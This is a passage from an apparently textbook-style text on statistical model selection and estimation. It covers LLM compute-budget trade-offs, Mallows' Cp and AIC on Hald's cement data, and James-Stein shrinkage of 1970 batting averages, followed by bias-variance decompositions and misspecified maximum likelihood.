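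This result concerns growth rates, and the constants can matter a lot. The bound for stochastic gradient descent contains the square of the condition number, which is the ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature of the training loss. The bound for ordinary gradient descent contains only the condition number itself, which is about 520 in the quadratic example. The analysis also assumes a fixed class and a linearly parametrized model, and it uses upper bounds in which the tolerance ρ only adds error, so it doesn't capture the benefit of early stopping in the ten-point example.

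### How developers of large language models divide the budget

Training a large language model is usually a large-scale problem in this sense. It takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) of training text, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a larger model only by using less text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard formula for the resulting loss, which has one term that shrinks as N grows and another that shrinks as D grows. These terms roughly correspond to approximation and estimation error, although the second also includes some optimization error, since more text means more training steps.

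The best-known rule for the split, 20 training tokens per parameter, comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that recent models with downloadable weights had about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio of data to active parameters, the parameters a model uses for any one token. Developers choose higher ratios mainly because a smaller model is cheaper to run once people start using it, a cost that Bottou and Bousquet's budget doesn't include. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for lowering loss at a fixed training cost.

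The best ratio is uncertain even for that narrower aim. *Skaling* (2026) extrapolated several fitted formulas to a training run about ten times larger than those in its data. Chinchilla's formula gave a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the alternatives gave 20 to 40.

If developers run short of new text, data again becomes the limit. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) examines training with a fixed amount of unique text, where extra computing can go only into a larger model or more passes over the same text. In the best runs, model size and the number of passes each grew roughly with the square root of total computing. Eventually the loss stopped improving, and every way of using more computing that the study considered then made it worse.

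## Choosing a regression model for cement data with Mallows' Cp and AIC

We could compare the line and the quadratic exactly because we knew the true curve and the noise. With real data an analyst has only the training losses, and the larger of two nested models never has the higher training loss. Mallows' Cp and Akaike's information criterion (AIC), two classic corrections, each add to the training loss an estimate of how much it understates the loss on new data. These corrections are for the average case, whereas the generalization bound for the thousand classifiers covers the worst case.

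A standard small example is a set of 13 batches of Portland cement that the statistician Anders Hald included in a 1952 textbook. The measurements come from a 1932 study, according to the dataset description *Hald.Cement*. The outcome is the heat that each batch gave off while hardening, between 72.5 and 115.9 calories per gram. The inputs are the percentages of four ingredients:

1. tricalcium aluminate
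2. tricalcium silicate
3. tetracalcium aluminoferrite
4. dicalcium silicate

Including or leaving out each of the four ingredients gives 16 possible linear regressions. The course notes *Lecture 9* list the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the training loss times 13. The model with no ingredients always predicts the average heat and has an RSS of 2,715.8. The best single ingredient (4) lowers the RSS to 883.9, the best pair (1 and 2) to 57.9, the best three (1, 2 and 4) to 47.97, and all four to 47.86. As with the line and the quadratic, adding a term never raises the training loss.

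Several subsets fit about equally well because the ingredient percentages carry overlapping information. The four percentages add up to between 95 and 99 in every batch, according to the dataset page *Hald*, so any three nearly determine the fourth. The percentages of ingredients 2 and 4 have a correlation of about −0.97.

### Expected optimism

Suppose someone mixes the same 13 recipes again and measures the heat again. The new measurement y′ᵢ has the same mean as the old one, yᵢ, but fresh noise. Let ŷᵢ be the prediction from a model fitted to the old measurements. Expected optimism is the average amount by which the loss on the new measurements exceeds the training loss. For a single batch,

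E[(y′ᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] − E[(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] = 2E[yᵢŷᵢ] − 2E[y′ᵢŷᵢ] = 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The squared terms cancel because y′ᵢ and yᵢ have the same distribution. The last step holds because y′ᵢ is independent of ŷᵢ, so E[y′ᵢŷᵢ] is just the product of the two means. Averaging over the n batches gives

expected optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

So training loss is misleading to the extent that each outcome influences its own prediction. The formula holds for any fitting method.

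Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, extended the idea to other losses, including classification error. In one example, he fitted a logistic regression on distance to 100 field-goal attempts by a professional football player. The model mispredicted 31 of them, and Efron estimated the optimism at only 1.2 percentage points. When he fitted the same model to 20 of the kicks, the training error was 40% and the estimated optimism rose to 6.6 points.

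For least squares the sum of covariances is easy to find. Take the model with no ingredients first. Each outcome makes up 1/13 of the average, so its covariance with its own prediction is σ²/13, where σ² is the noise variance. The 13 covariances add up to σ². In a regression with p coefficients (including the intercept), every prediction is a weighted sum of all the outcomes, and the weights that outcomes have in their own predictions always add up to p. The covariances then add up to pσ², and

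expected optimism = 2pσ²/n

Half of this is the estimation error pσ²/n from the previous section. The other half arises because the fitted coefficients partly fit the noise in the sample, which lowers the training loss below that of the best possible coefficients.

The result holds even if the model omits an ingredient. The omission makes the predictions worse, but for the same 13 recipes it raises the training loss and the loss on new measurements by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change.

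### From optimism to Cp

Adding the expected optimism to the training loss gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on new measurements, RSS/n + 2pσ²/n. Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, used a rescaled version:

Cp = RSS/σ² + 2p − n

(The C is for Cuthbert Daniel, with whom Mallows discussed the idea around Christmas 1963.) If a subset leaves out no predictors that matter, its Cp should be close to p.

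The analyst still needs σ². The usual estimate divides the RSS of the model with all the ingredients by n − p, which here gives 47.86/8 = 5.98.

| Ingredients | p | RSS | Training loss | Estimated optimism | Estimated loss on new measurements | Cp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 883.87 | 67.99 | 1.84 | 69.8 | 138.7 |
| 1, 4 | 3 | 74.76 | 5.75 | 2.76 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 57.90 | 4.45 | 2.76 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
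| 1, 3, 4 | 4 | 50.84 | 3.91 | 3.68 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 48.11 | 3.70 | 3.68 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 47.97 | 3.69 | 3.68 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| All four | 5 | 47.86 | 3.68 | 4.60 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

These values agree with the table in Penn State's *Best Subsets Regression, Adjusted R-Sq, Mallows Cp*. The model with ingredients 1 and 2 has the lowest Cp. For the model with all four ingredients, the estimated optimism is larger than the training loss.

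The full model's Cp of 5.0 in the bottom row equals p by construction, because σ² comes from that model, so it is not evidence that the model is adequate. As Penn State notes, the method assumes the full model has no bias, and the analyst cannot test this without further information. If the heat also depended on an ingredient nobody recorded, σ² would be too high and so would every penalty.

Mallows would not have taken the difference between a Cp of 2.7 and one of 3.0 very seriously. Adding a useless ingredient raises Cp by 1 on average, but with a standard deviation of about 1.4, even when σ² is known almost exactly. Mallows warned against attaching significance to differences of a few units, and he rejected the practice of simply choosing the subset with the lowest Cp. He thought Cp was mainly useful for showing an analyst how ambiguous the data are.

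### Deriving AIC

Akaike's criterion starts from likelihood instead of squared error. A statistical model assigns a probability density to the data, and its log-likelihood is the logarithm of that density. Let θ̂ be the parameter values that maximize the log-likelihood of the sample, and let k be the number of parameters. The log-likelihood at θ̂ is too high as an estimate of what the same θ̂ would achieve on n new cases. To find out by how much, suppose first that the model is correct, with true parameter θ₀. *Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018) splits the gap into three parts:

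- The log-likelihood of the sample at θ̂, minus its log-likelihood at θ₀. This is never negative, because θ̂ maximizes the first quantity. In large samples it averages k/2.
- The log-likelihood of the sample at θ₀, minus the expected log-likelihood of n new cases at θ₀. This averages zero, because θ₀ does not depend on the sample.
- The expected log-likelihood of n new cases at θ₀, minus the same quantity at θ̂. This is never negative either, because θ₀ is the best value for new cases. It also averages k/2.

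The k/2 arises because the log-likelihood is close to a parabola near its peak. In suitable units, each of the k coordinates of θ̂ − θ₀ is roughly a standard normal variable. Moving away from the peak by that amount lowers the log-likelihood by half the amount's square, which averages 1/2 per coordinate.

The total is k. Akaike multiplied everything by −2, so that lower values are better:

AIC = −2 × (maximized log-likelihood) + 2k

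For a linear regression with normal noise, AIC is n ln(RSS/n) + 2p, apart from terms that are the same for every subset. For the cement data, AIC is 25.42 for ingredients 1 and 2, 24.97 for 1, 2 and 4, 25.01 for 1, 2 and 3, and 26.94 for all four. Minimizing AIC would therefore select 1, 2 and 4, while minimizing Cp would select 1 and 2.

Both criteria add a penalty of 2 for the extra coefficient, so they must disagree because they measure the improvement in fit differently. Adding ingredient 4 to the pair lowers the RSS by 9.93. Cp divides this by 5.98 to get 1.7, which is less than the penalty. In AIC the improvement is 13 × ln(57.90/47.97), or 2.4, which is more than the penalty. AIC effectively divides by RSS/n, which is around 4 here and underestimates the noise variance because fitting has already reduced the RSS.

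This difference would hardly matter with many more batches, but with 13, the large-sample step in the derivation is a poor approximation. For linear regression with normal noise, an exact calculation replaces 2k with 2kn/(n − k − 1), where k also counts the noise variance. The penalty is then 13.0 for the pair and 18.6 for the three ingredients. The extra 5.6 far exceeds the gain of 2.4, so the corrected AIC also selects ingredients 1 and 2.

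### Takeuchi's correction for a wrong model

The derivation assumed that some parameter value makes the model true. Under class misspecification no such value exists, and θ̂ settles around the pseudo-true parameter instead. The three parts are still there, but the first and third no longer average k/2. In 1976 the statistician Kei Takeuchi derived a penalty for this case, which replaces k with

tr(H⁻¹C)

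Here H is the average curvature of the loss (the negative log-likelihood of one case) at the pseudo-true parameter, C is the covariance matrix of the loss gradient across cases, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. C determines how much θ̂ varies between samples, and H determines how much that variation raises the expected loss. When the model is correct, the two matrices are equal and the trace is the number of parameters.

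Suppose an analyst fits a model with one parameter, the mean, and assumes a noise variance of 1 when it is really 4. The curvature is 1 whatever the data, and the gradient has variance 4, so the correct penalty is 4. AIC uses a penalty of 1, the number of parameters, so it would understate the optimism by a factor of four.

Takeuchi's criterion is less popular than AIC because the analyst has to estimate both matrices. The full cement model has five coefficients and a noise variance, so C has 21 distinct entries, and the analyst has only 13 batches to estimate them from.

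The size of neural networks makes Takeuchi's information criterion hard to calculate exactly. In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) estimate that an exact calculation would need nearly 200 terabytes of memory even for a small image classifier. They used less demanding approximations on more than 5,000 trained networks. The estimates correlated well with the gap between training and validation loss for networks close to the "neural tangent kernel" regime, in which a very wide network changes so little during training that it behaves almost like a linear model. Further from that regime, the correlation disappeared. This fits the theory, since the derivation assumes a single well-defined minimum with a roughly parabolic shape, and most neural networks have many equivalent minima.

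### New measurements on old recipes, or new recipes

Cp estimates the error on new measurements of the same 13 recipes. That suits a designed experiment, and Mallows explicitly treated the inputs as fixed. But a cement maker more often wants predictions for untried recipes, and population risk measures the error of those predictions.

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, prove that for least squares the error on new inputs is never lower on average than the error on new outcomes at the old inputs. They split the difference into two parts:

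- Excess variance. Errors in the coefficients matter more for a recipe unlike those in the sample. If the inputs are normally distributed, this part is exactly (σ²p/n) × (p + 1)/(n − p − 1).
- Excess bias. If the true relationship is not linear, least squares picks the coefficients that keep the misfit small at the inputs in the sample. At other inputs the misfit tends to be larger.

The ingredient percentages are not normally distributed, so the first formula is only a rough guide. It raises the estimated loss from 7.2 to about 7.8 for ingredients 1 and 2, from 7.4 to 8.5 for ingredients 1, 2 and 4, and from 8.3 to about 10 for all four.

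Excess bias is harder to correct for, because its size depends on the unknown true function. In simulations with 100 cases, 50 inputs and a nonlinear true function, Rosset and Tibshirani found that the excess bias was larger than the bias at the old inputs. A version of Cp with only the variance correction did very poorly in such cases. Luo and Zhu (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models*, derive the leading term of the total optimism for new inputs when a linear model is wrong. For the line fitted to x² in the previous section, their formula gives an optimism about 8% higher than 2pσ²/n.

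Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids these formulas by fitting the model 13 times, each time leaving out one batch and predicting its heat from the other 12. The resulting estimate of the error on new inputs is almost unbiased and doesn't assume linearity or a value for σ², but it can be noisy. On Penn State's figures, ingredients 1, 2 and 4 account for 96.9% of the variation in the left-out batches, compared with 96.5% for 1 and 2 and 95.9% for all four. So cross-validation slightly favours the three ingredients, while the variance formula favours the pair by more than Cp does. Thirteen batches are probably too few to determine which choice is better.

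### Counting the search

The penalty 2pσ²/n is right for a subset that the analyst chose before seeing the heat measurements. It is too small for a subset found by searching, because the search favors subsets that fit the sample well by chance. The same effect made the best of a thousand guessing classifiers look better than it was.

The covariance formula still holds if we treat the search as part of the fitting method. Suppose there are ten useless ingredients, uncorrelated with one another, and plenty of data. Mallows shows that minimizing Cp is then equivalent to keeping each ingredient whose estimated coefficient is more than √2 standard errors from zero. A useless ingredient passes this test 15.7% of the time, so the selected model contains about 1.6 of the ten on average, and the penalty counts only those 1.6 coefficients. But the ingredients that pass are the ones with the most noise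 in their coefficients, so the covariances add up to 5.7σ² instead of 1.6σ². The correct penalty for the ten ingredients is therefore more than three times as large as the one in Cp.

The degrees of freedom of a fitting method are the sum of the covariances divided by σ². Tibshirani (2014) calls the part due to selection "search degrees of freedom" and derives an exact expression for it when the inputs are uncorrelated. Smaller searches have a similar effect. Tibshirani and Rosset, in *Excess Optimism*, study the further bias that appears when an analyst sets a single tuning parameter by minimizing an estimate of prediction error.

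Selecting by Cp can still help. In the example with ten useless ingredients, it reduces the estimation error they cause from 10σ²/n to 5.7σ²/n. But whether it helps depends on the true coefficients. Mallows found that if every coefficient is 1.88 standard errors from zero, the search often discards ingredients that matter, and the expected error from estimating and omitting ingredients is 65% higher than if the analyst had kept them all.

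To get a score that isn't biased by the search, an analyst can repeat the whole search inside each round of cross-validation or hold out some batches until the end, but neither option is attractive with only 13 batches.

### Models that fit every case exactly

Many modern models have more parameters than training cases and fit every case perfectly. For any such model ŷᵢ = yᵢ, so each covariance is σ², the degrees of freedom equal n, and the expected optimism is 2σ². Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, point out that classical degrees of freedom are therefore useless for comparing these models. In Sohl-Dickstein's experiment, the wild curve with 10 parameters and the smooth one with 10,000 both have 10 degrees of freedom.

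The figure of 2σ² is correct for new outcomes at the old inputs, where every perfect fit reproduces the old noise and does equally badly. The curves differ between the training points. Patil and colleagues therefore define a new measure from the optimism for new inputs. They ask how many coefficients an ordinary, correctly specified regression would need to have the same optimism. With d normally distributed inputs, that regression has an optimism of

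σ² × (d/n + d/(n − d − 1))

Two models can both fit 100 noisy cases perfectly and have different values of d. Solving for d gives about 50 if a model's loss on new cases is 1.5σ², and about 76 if the loss is 4σ².

In one of their simulations with 100 cases, Patil and colleagues increased the number of inputs from 1 to 300. When several sets of coefficients fitted the data perfectly, they used the set whose squares had the smallest sum. The loss on new cases peaked near 100 inputs and then fell, a pattern known as double descent. Beyond 100 inputs, the version of their measure based only on how strongly a model fits pure noise also fell. The model that predicted best had more than 100 coefficients but a fairly low complexity on the new scale.

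This is a useful way to describe such models, but it cannot replace Cp as a shortcut. Mallows estimated the loss on new data from the number of coefficients, whereas Patil and colleagues need an estimate of that loss, for example from cross-validation, before they can calculate the complexity.

### A good predictor of the wrong thing

Every quantity in these corrections comes from the recorded outcomes and the model's predictions of them. Suppose the instrument that measured the heat read 10% too high, plus 5 calories per gram. The least-squares predictions would contain the same error. The RSS of every subset and the estimate of σ² would both rise by 21%, so every Cp in the table would stay the same. Every AIC would rise by the same amount, so the AIC ranking would not change either.

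The same is true if heat is accurately measured but is not what the user cares about. A dam builder may want a low-heat recipe because heat can crack thick concrete. Heat is then a proxy for cracking, which also depends on the concrete's strength and how fast it cools. Cp would still select ingredients 1 and 2, and the resulting model might predict heat very well for a recipe whose concrete cracks.

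## Shrinking baseball averages: accepting bias to reduce noise

Cp and AIC correct a fitted model's score without changing its predictions. Shrinkage changes the predictions by pulling each estimate toward a common value, which biases most of the estimates but makes them less noisy.

The classic example comes from baseball, where a player's batting average is his hits divided by his at-bats (turns at the plate, excluding walks and a few other outcomes). In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) took 18 major-league players who each had 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season and predicted their averages for the rest of it. The obvious prediction is each player's average so far, which is also the ERM answer because it minimizes squared error over his own 45 at-bats. After so few at-bats, that average depends heavily on luck. A player with a true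 average of .265 will hit below .200 or above .330 about a third of the time.

Efron and Morris first converted each average Y to a score X = √45 × arcsin(2Y − 1). On this scale the noise has a variance of about 1 for every player. They then applied a version of the James-Stein estimator:

estimate for player i = X̄ + (1 − (k − 3)/V)(Xᵢ − X̄)

Here k is the number of players, X̄ is their mean score and V is the sum of the scores' squared deviations from X̄. With k = 18 and V = 18.95, the factor in front of the last bracket is 0.209, so each player's estimate is about a fifth as far from the mean as his score is.

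Roberto Clemente led the group with 18 hits, an average of .400 and a score of −1.35. The group's mean score was −3.32, so his estimate is −3.32 + 0.209 × 1.97 = −2.91, which converts back to .290. (Efron and Morris print the mean as −3.275, but the scores they list average −3.32, and that value reproduces their .290.)

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
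| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the transformed scale, the total squared error over all 18 players was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 players. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* repeats the exercise without the transformation and gets a similar ratio of squared errors, 0.28. In batting-average units, the root-mean-square error falls from .065 to .034.

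Here shrinkage reduced error by 71%, though the statistician John Tukey had said in 1972 that such methods would achieve no more than 10% in practice. One season of 18 players is a small test, but Efron and Morris say they considered no examples beyond the three they published, and they deliberately included Clemente as a hard case.

Most of the gain comes from giving less weight to each player's own record. Predicting the group mean for every player would have given a total error of 5.66, not much worse than the 5.01 from shrinkage.

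### What shrinkage trades

Let θ be a player's true score, θ̂ an estimate of it, and m the average of θ̂ over repeated samples. Write the error as (θ̂ − m) + (m − θ) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because θ̂ − m does, which leaves

E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = E[(θ̂ − m)²] + (m − θ)²

The first term on the right is the variance and the second is the squared bias. (For predictions of a new outcome, the noise in that outcome adds a third term that no estimate can reduce.)

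Suppose each player's estimate keeps a fixed fraction c of his observed score's distance from the group mean. The total variance over the 18 players is then 1 + 17c², where the 1 comes from noise in the group mean. The total squared bias is (1 − c)² times the spread of the true scores, Σ(θᵢ − θ̄)². If we take the rest of the season as the truth, that spread is 5.66.

| Fraction kept | Variance | Squared bias | Expected total error |
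|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw averages) | 18.00 | 0 | 18.00 |
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 1.41 | 6.66 |
| 0.209 | 1.74 | 3.54 | 5.28 |
| 0 (group mean for all) | 1.00 | 5.66 | 6.66 |

The raw averages are unbiased but are by far the worst estimates. The best fraction would have been 0.25, but finding it requires the true scores, which aren't available in April. The James-Stein formula instead estimates the fraction from V. If the scores are barely more spread out than noise alone would make them, V is small and the formula shrinks them heavily.

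The method's expected total squared error is never higher than that of the raw scores, whatever the true values are. Stein (1956) showed in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* that the raw scores can always be improved on when there are at least three of them, and he and Willard James published the formula in 1961.

The proof uses the covariance argument from the cement data. Take N scores zᵢ with true values μᵢ and noise variance 1, and shrink them toward zero, so that μ̂ᵢ = (1 − (N − 2)/S)zᵢ, where S is the sum of the squared scores. Then

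E[Σ(μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ)²] = E[Σ(zᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)²] − N + 2Σ Cov(μ̂ᵢ, zᵢ)

For normal noise, each covariance equals the average rate at which μ̂ᵢ changes as zᵢ changes. These rates add up to N − (N − 2)²/S, and Σ(zᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² is (N − 2)²/S. Putting these in gives

E[Σ(μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ)²] = N − E[(N − 2)²/S]

The raw scores have an expected error of N, so shrinkage wins whatever the true values are, provided N is at least 3. (Shrinking toward an estimated mean, as with the batters, requires at least 4.)

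The guaranteed improvement can be very small, though. For the batters, Efron and Morris's bound on the expected total error is 7.1, compared with an expected 18 for the raw scores. If the true scores were ten times as far apart, the bound would be 17.6. The theorem still holds if someone pools batters with unrelated quantities, but doing so is usually pointless.

### The expected true value behind a noisy score

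A Bayesian argument leads to the same formula. Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean M and variance A, and a score X is a true value θ plus independent normal noise with variance σ². The expected true value given the score is then a straight line in X with slope Cov(θ, X)/Var(X). The noise is independent of θ, so the covariance is just A, and

E[θ | X] = M + (A/(A + σ²))(X − M)

The Bayesian estimate moves each score toward the mean, keeping a fraction of its distance from the mean equal to the true variance divided by the total variance, A/(A + σ²). James-Stein estimates the unknown fraction to remove, σ²/(A + σ²), with (k − 3)/V, which equals it on average. For ten values with A = σ² = 1 and a known mean, the expected total error is 10 for the raw scores, 5 for the exact Bayesian estimates and 6 for James-Stein.

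This corrects regressional Goodhart, the disappointment that follows when a high score is partly luck. E[θ | X] is the average true value among all cases with that score, so it already allows for the luck usually present in a high score, and picking the case with the highest score adds no further bias. The six leading batters had a raw average of .348 and shrunken estimates averaging .280, and they hit .281 for the rest of the season.

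When every score has the same amount of noise, shrinkage preserves the ranking. A club that wanted the best hitter would still pick Clemente, but would expect less of him. When the noise is unequal, shrinkage can change the choice. In another example, Efron and Morris estimated how common the infection toxoplasmosis was in 36 cities in El Salvador, relative to the rate expected from the ages of the people tested. The city with the highest raw rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 points. The runner-up was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. Shrinkage reduced the first figure to 3.5% and the second only to 19%, so someone looking for the worst-affected city would now choose the runner-up.

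The right amount of shrinkage depends on the noise model. An analyst who assumed half the true noise variance for the batters would keep about 60% of each deviation and predict about .315 for the top six, still far above .281. The right fraction can also vary with the score. If a few scores contain gross recording errors, extreme scores should be shrunk by a larger fraction than moderate ones.

### Ridge regression and early stopping

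Ridge regression, with its penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, shrinks those coefficients toward zero. Take first the simple case where the inputs are uncorrelated and have a mean square of one. If β̂ is the least-squares value of a coefficient, ridge chooses the β that minimizes

(β − β̂)² + λβ²

The solution is β̂/(1 + λ). The noise variance of β̂ is about σ²/n, so if A is now the variance of the true coefficients around zero, setting λ = σ²/(nA) reproduces the Bayesian fraction. Increasing λ adds bias and reduces variance. With ten times as much data, the best λ is a tenth as large because there is less noise to remove.

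Early stopping also accepts bias to reduce variance. In the quadratic example, the excess risk is (1 − s)²A + s²σ²/n, where s is the fraction of the distance covered and A is the excess risk from leaving a combination out. The first term is squared bias and the second is variance. The best s is A/(A + σ²/n), which is the same as the Bayesian fraction. For the shallow dip with ten points, it is 13%.

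The two methods shrink different combinations by different amounts. Let h be the mean square of a combination over the inputs, which is small for one that barely affects the predictions. Ridge keeps a fraction h/(h + λ) of its least-squares value. Gradient descent with the earlier step size of 0.5 keeps 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ after t steps. If we choose λ so that ridge treats the shallow dip just as 30 steps of gradient descent do, the fractions for the quadratic are roughly as follows:

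| Mean square h | Kept after 30 steps | Kept by ridge, λ = 0.032 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.12 | 98% | 79% |
| 0.0027 (the shallow dip) | 8% | 8% |

Both methods leave the well-measured combinations mostly unchanged and suppress the one that ten points barely determine. Early stopping separates the two kinds more sharply, whereas ridge also removes a fifth of the middle combination, which the data determine fairly well.

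The pull can be toward something other than zero. The batters' estimates move toward the group mean, and developers of language models often penalize departures from a base model.

### Bias is not approximation error

Bias and variance closely resemble approximation and estimation error, the parts of excess risk that come from a limited hypothesis class and a finite sample, respectively. Brown and Ali found many sources that treat the two pairs as equivalent. The pairs match for ordinary linear least squares, at least when the fitted coefficients are unbiased, but they don't match at all for the shrunken batting averages.

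The hypothesis class there is every possible list of 18 scores. It contains the truth, so the approximation error is zero. The raw averages minimize training loss and have an estimation error of 18. Shrinkage moves away from that minimum, which counts as optimization error, and the change in expected error is 5.28 − 18 = −12.72. So the same total has two breakdowns:

- 3.54 of squared bias plus 1.74 of variance
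- 0 of approximation error, plus 18 of estimation error, minus 12.72 of optimization error.

The bias comes entirely from the pull toward the group and has nothing to do with a limited class.

The reverse can also happen, with approximation error but no estimation error. Suppose there are three equally common inputs, low, middle and high. The outcome is always 0 for low inputs and 1 for high ones, and for middle inputs it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The class contains only two rules. Both predict 0 for low inputs and 1 for high ones, but for middle inputs one predicts 0 and the other predicts 1. Under squared error, each rule is off by 1/2 from the best prediction at the middle input, so the approximation error is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Both rules are equally good, so the estimation error is zero.

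When ERM chooses between the two rules on samples with an odd number of middle cases, it picks each rule half the time, so the average prediction at the middle input is 1/2, which is correct. The bias is therefore zero and the variance is 1/12. The average of the two rules lies outside the class and predicts better than either. Brown and Ali found the same effect in regression trees, whose bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six although their approximation error did not.

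The decomposition also does not imply that reducing bias must always increase variance. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) traces the popular version of that claim to a 1992 paper by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat. Their own neural-network experiments showed variance falling as the networks grew, which they attributed partly to convergence problems. Neal measured bias and variance in networks of increasing width and found that both can fall together. *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models* (Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that in ensembles of deep classifiers, squared bias roughly equals variance on individual cases that the ensemble classifies correctly. The trade-off is real for the batters because only c changes, whereas widening a network changes much more.

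*Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) proves that a clean bias-variance split exists for a family of losses related to Bregman divergences, which includes squared error. Zero-one loss has no such split, although its approximation and estimation errors are still well defined.

### Clemente's complaint

James-Stein guarantees a lower expected total error, but it can make the estimate for an individual player worse. Clemente could fairly object to his estimate. He had been an exceptional hitter for years, yet the formula treated his .400 average as mostly luck because the other 17 players were hitting less. Efron and Morris calculate that, with 18 players, the expected squared error for a single unusual player can be up to 4.6 times that of his raw average.

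A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows the same pattern. Nine of its ten true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Shrinkage lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all of the first nine values, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

Efron and Morris respond by limiting how far any estimate may move. With a cap of 0.68 standard deviations, the largest expected error for any one player drops from 4.6 to 1.52, and the method keeps 80% of the expected reduction in error. Clemente's prediction becomes .351, close to the .346 he went on to hit.

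The cap can make a prediction worse, as it did for Thurman Munson this season. He started at .178 and hit .316 afterwards, but the cap lowered his prediction from .244 to .218. Clemente's result also supports the cap less than it seems to, because his shrunken estimate without the cap was .056 too low and his raw average was .054 too high, which is nearly the same error.

A better solution is to shrink Clemente toward a different value. The textbook chapter extends the formula to shrink each case toward a regression prediction based on other information about it, which for Clemente could be his record in earlier seasons. The original formula wrongly treated him as a typical member of the group, and a cap only limits the resulting error. But to use the extension, someone must have relevant information and decide which other players are comparable. If an individual's error matters much more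 than the total and no such information exists, the raw average may be safer.

### If batting average is the wrong measure

A club wants runs and wins, but batting average is a poor measure of a player's contribution to them because it counts a single the same as a home run and ignores walks and fielding. Let W be a player's worth to the club. Under the same normal model, the best estimate of W from his score X has slope Cov(W, X)/Var(X) instead of A/(A + σ²). The early-season averages are enough to estimate Var(X), but estimating Cov(W, X) requires data on worth.

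Two players with the same average get the same shrunken estimate, even if one draws 100 walks a season and the other 20. With 4,500 at-bats instead of 45, each would keep about 96% of his distance from the group mean, and the estimates would be nearly free of noise but still the same for both players.

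## What a wrong model converges to with unlimited data

As an analyst fits a wrong model to more and more data, the noise in her estimate becomes negligible and the estimate converges to a definite value. That value can depend on which cases she studied.

Take the line fitted to x² again. With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted line converges to x − 1/6, which has a slope of 1. Now suppose a second analyst studies the same relationship with the same noise, but her inputs run from 0 to 2. The slope of a least-squares line converges to

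Cov(x, y)/Var(x)

The first analyst's slope converges to (1/12)/(1/12) = 1. The second analyst's slope converges to (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, and her line to 2x − 2/3, even though the same law connects x and y in both cases. With 1,000 points each, their 95% confidence intervals for the slope would be about 0.93 to 1.07 and 1.95 to 2.05, and more data would narrow the intervals around these different values.

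When no parameter value in the model is true, statisticians call the value to which the estimate converges the pseudo-true parameter. If both analysts had fitted quadratics, their estimates would have converged to the same three coefficients. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) prove that the best line can change with the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relationship is not a line. They suggest this is one reason why studies of the same question report different coefficients. Differences in the inputs' ranges are easy to see with a single input but can be impossible to detect with many.

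The slope also doesn't indicate how wrong the model is. Inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 would give the same slope of 2 as inputs between 0 and 2, but the mean squared misfit would be 10,000 times smaller, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch.

### Why maximum likelihood finds the nearest model

The general result covers any model fitted by maximum likelihood. Peter Huber proved in 1967 that, under suitable conditions, the estimates converge and scatter around their limit in a roughly normal distribution, even if the true distribution is not in the model. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, characterized the limit as the parameter value that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. If g is the true density and f is the model's, this divergence is

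D(g‖f) = E[log(g(X)/f(X))]

where X comes from g. It is the average log-likelihood per case that someone loses by using f instead of g. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.105 to a model that says 80% and 0.382 to one that says 20%.

Lecture notes from Stanford sketch the proof:

1. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood at each parameter value θ approaches E[log f(X|θ)].
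2. That expectation equals E[log g(X)] − D(g‖f(·|θ)).
3. The first term does not depend on θ, so the θ with the highest expected log-likelihood is the one with the smallest divergence.

A full proof requires a unique minimum. It also requires the first step to hold for all values of θ at once, for the same reason that the bound for the thousand classifiers had to cover every filter. Maximum likelihood is ERM with −log f as the loss, so the theorem means that, with unlimited data, minimizing training loss leads to the lowest population risk available in the class.

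For a regression with normal noise of constant variance σ², the population risk under this loss is

(squared-error risk)/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

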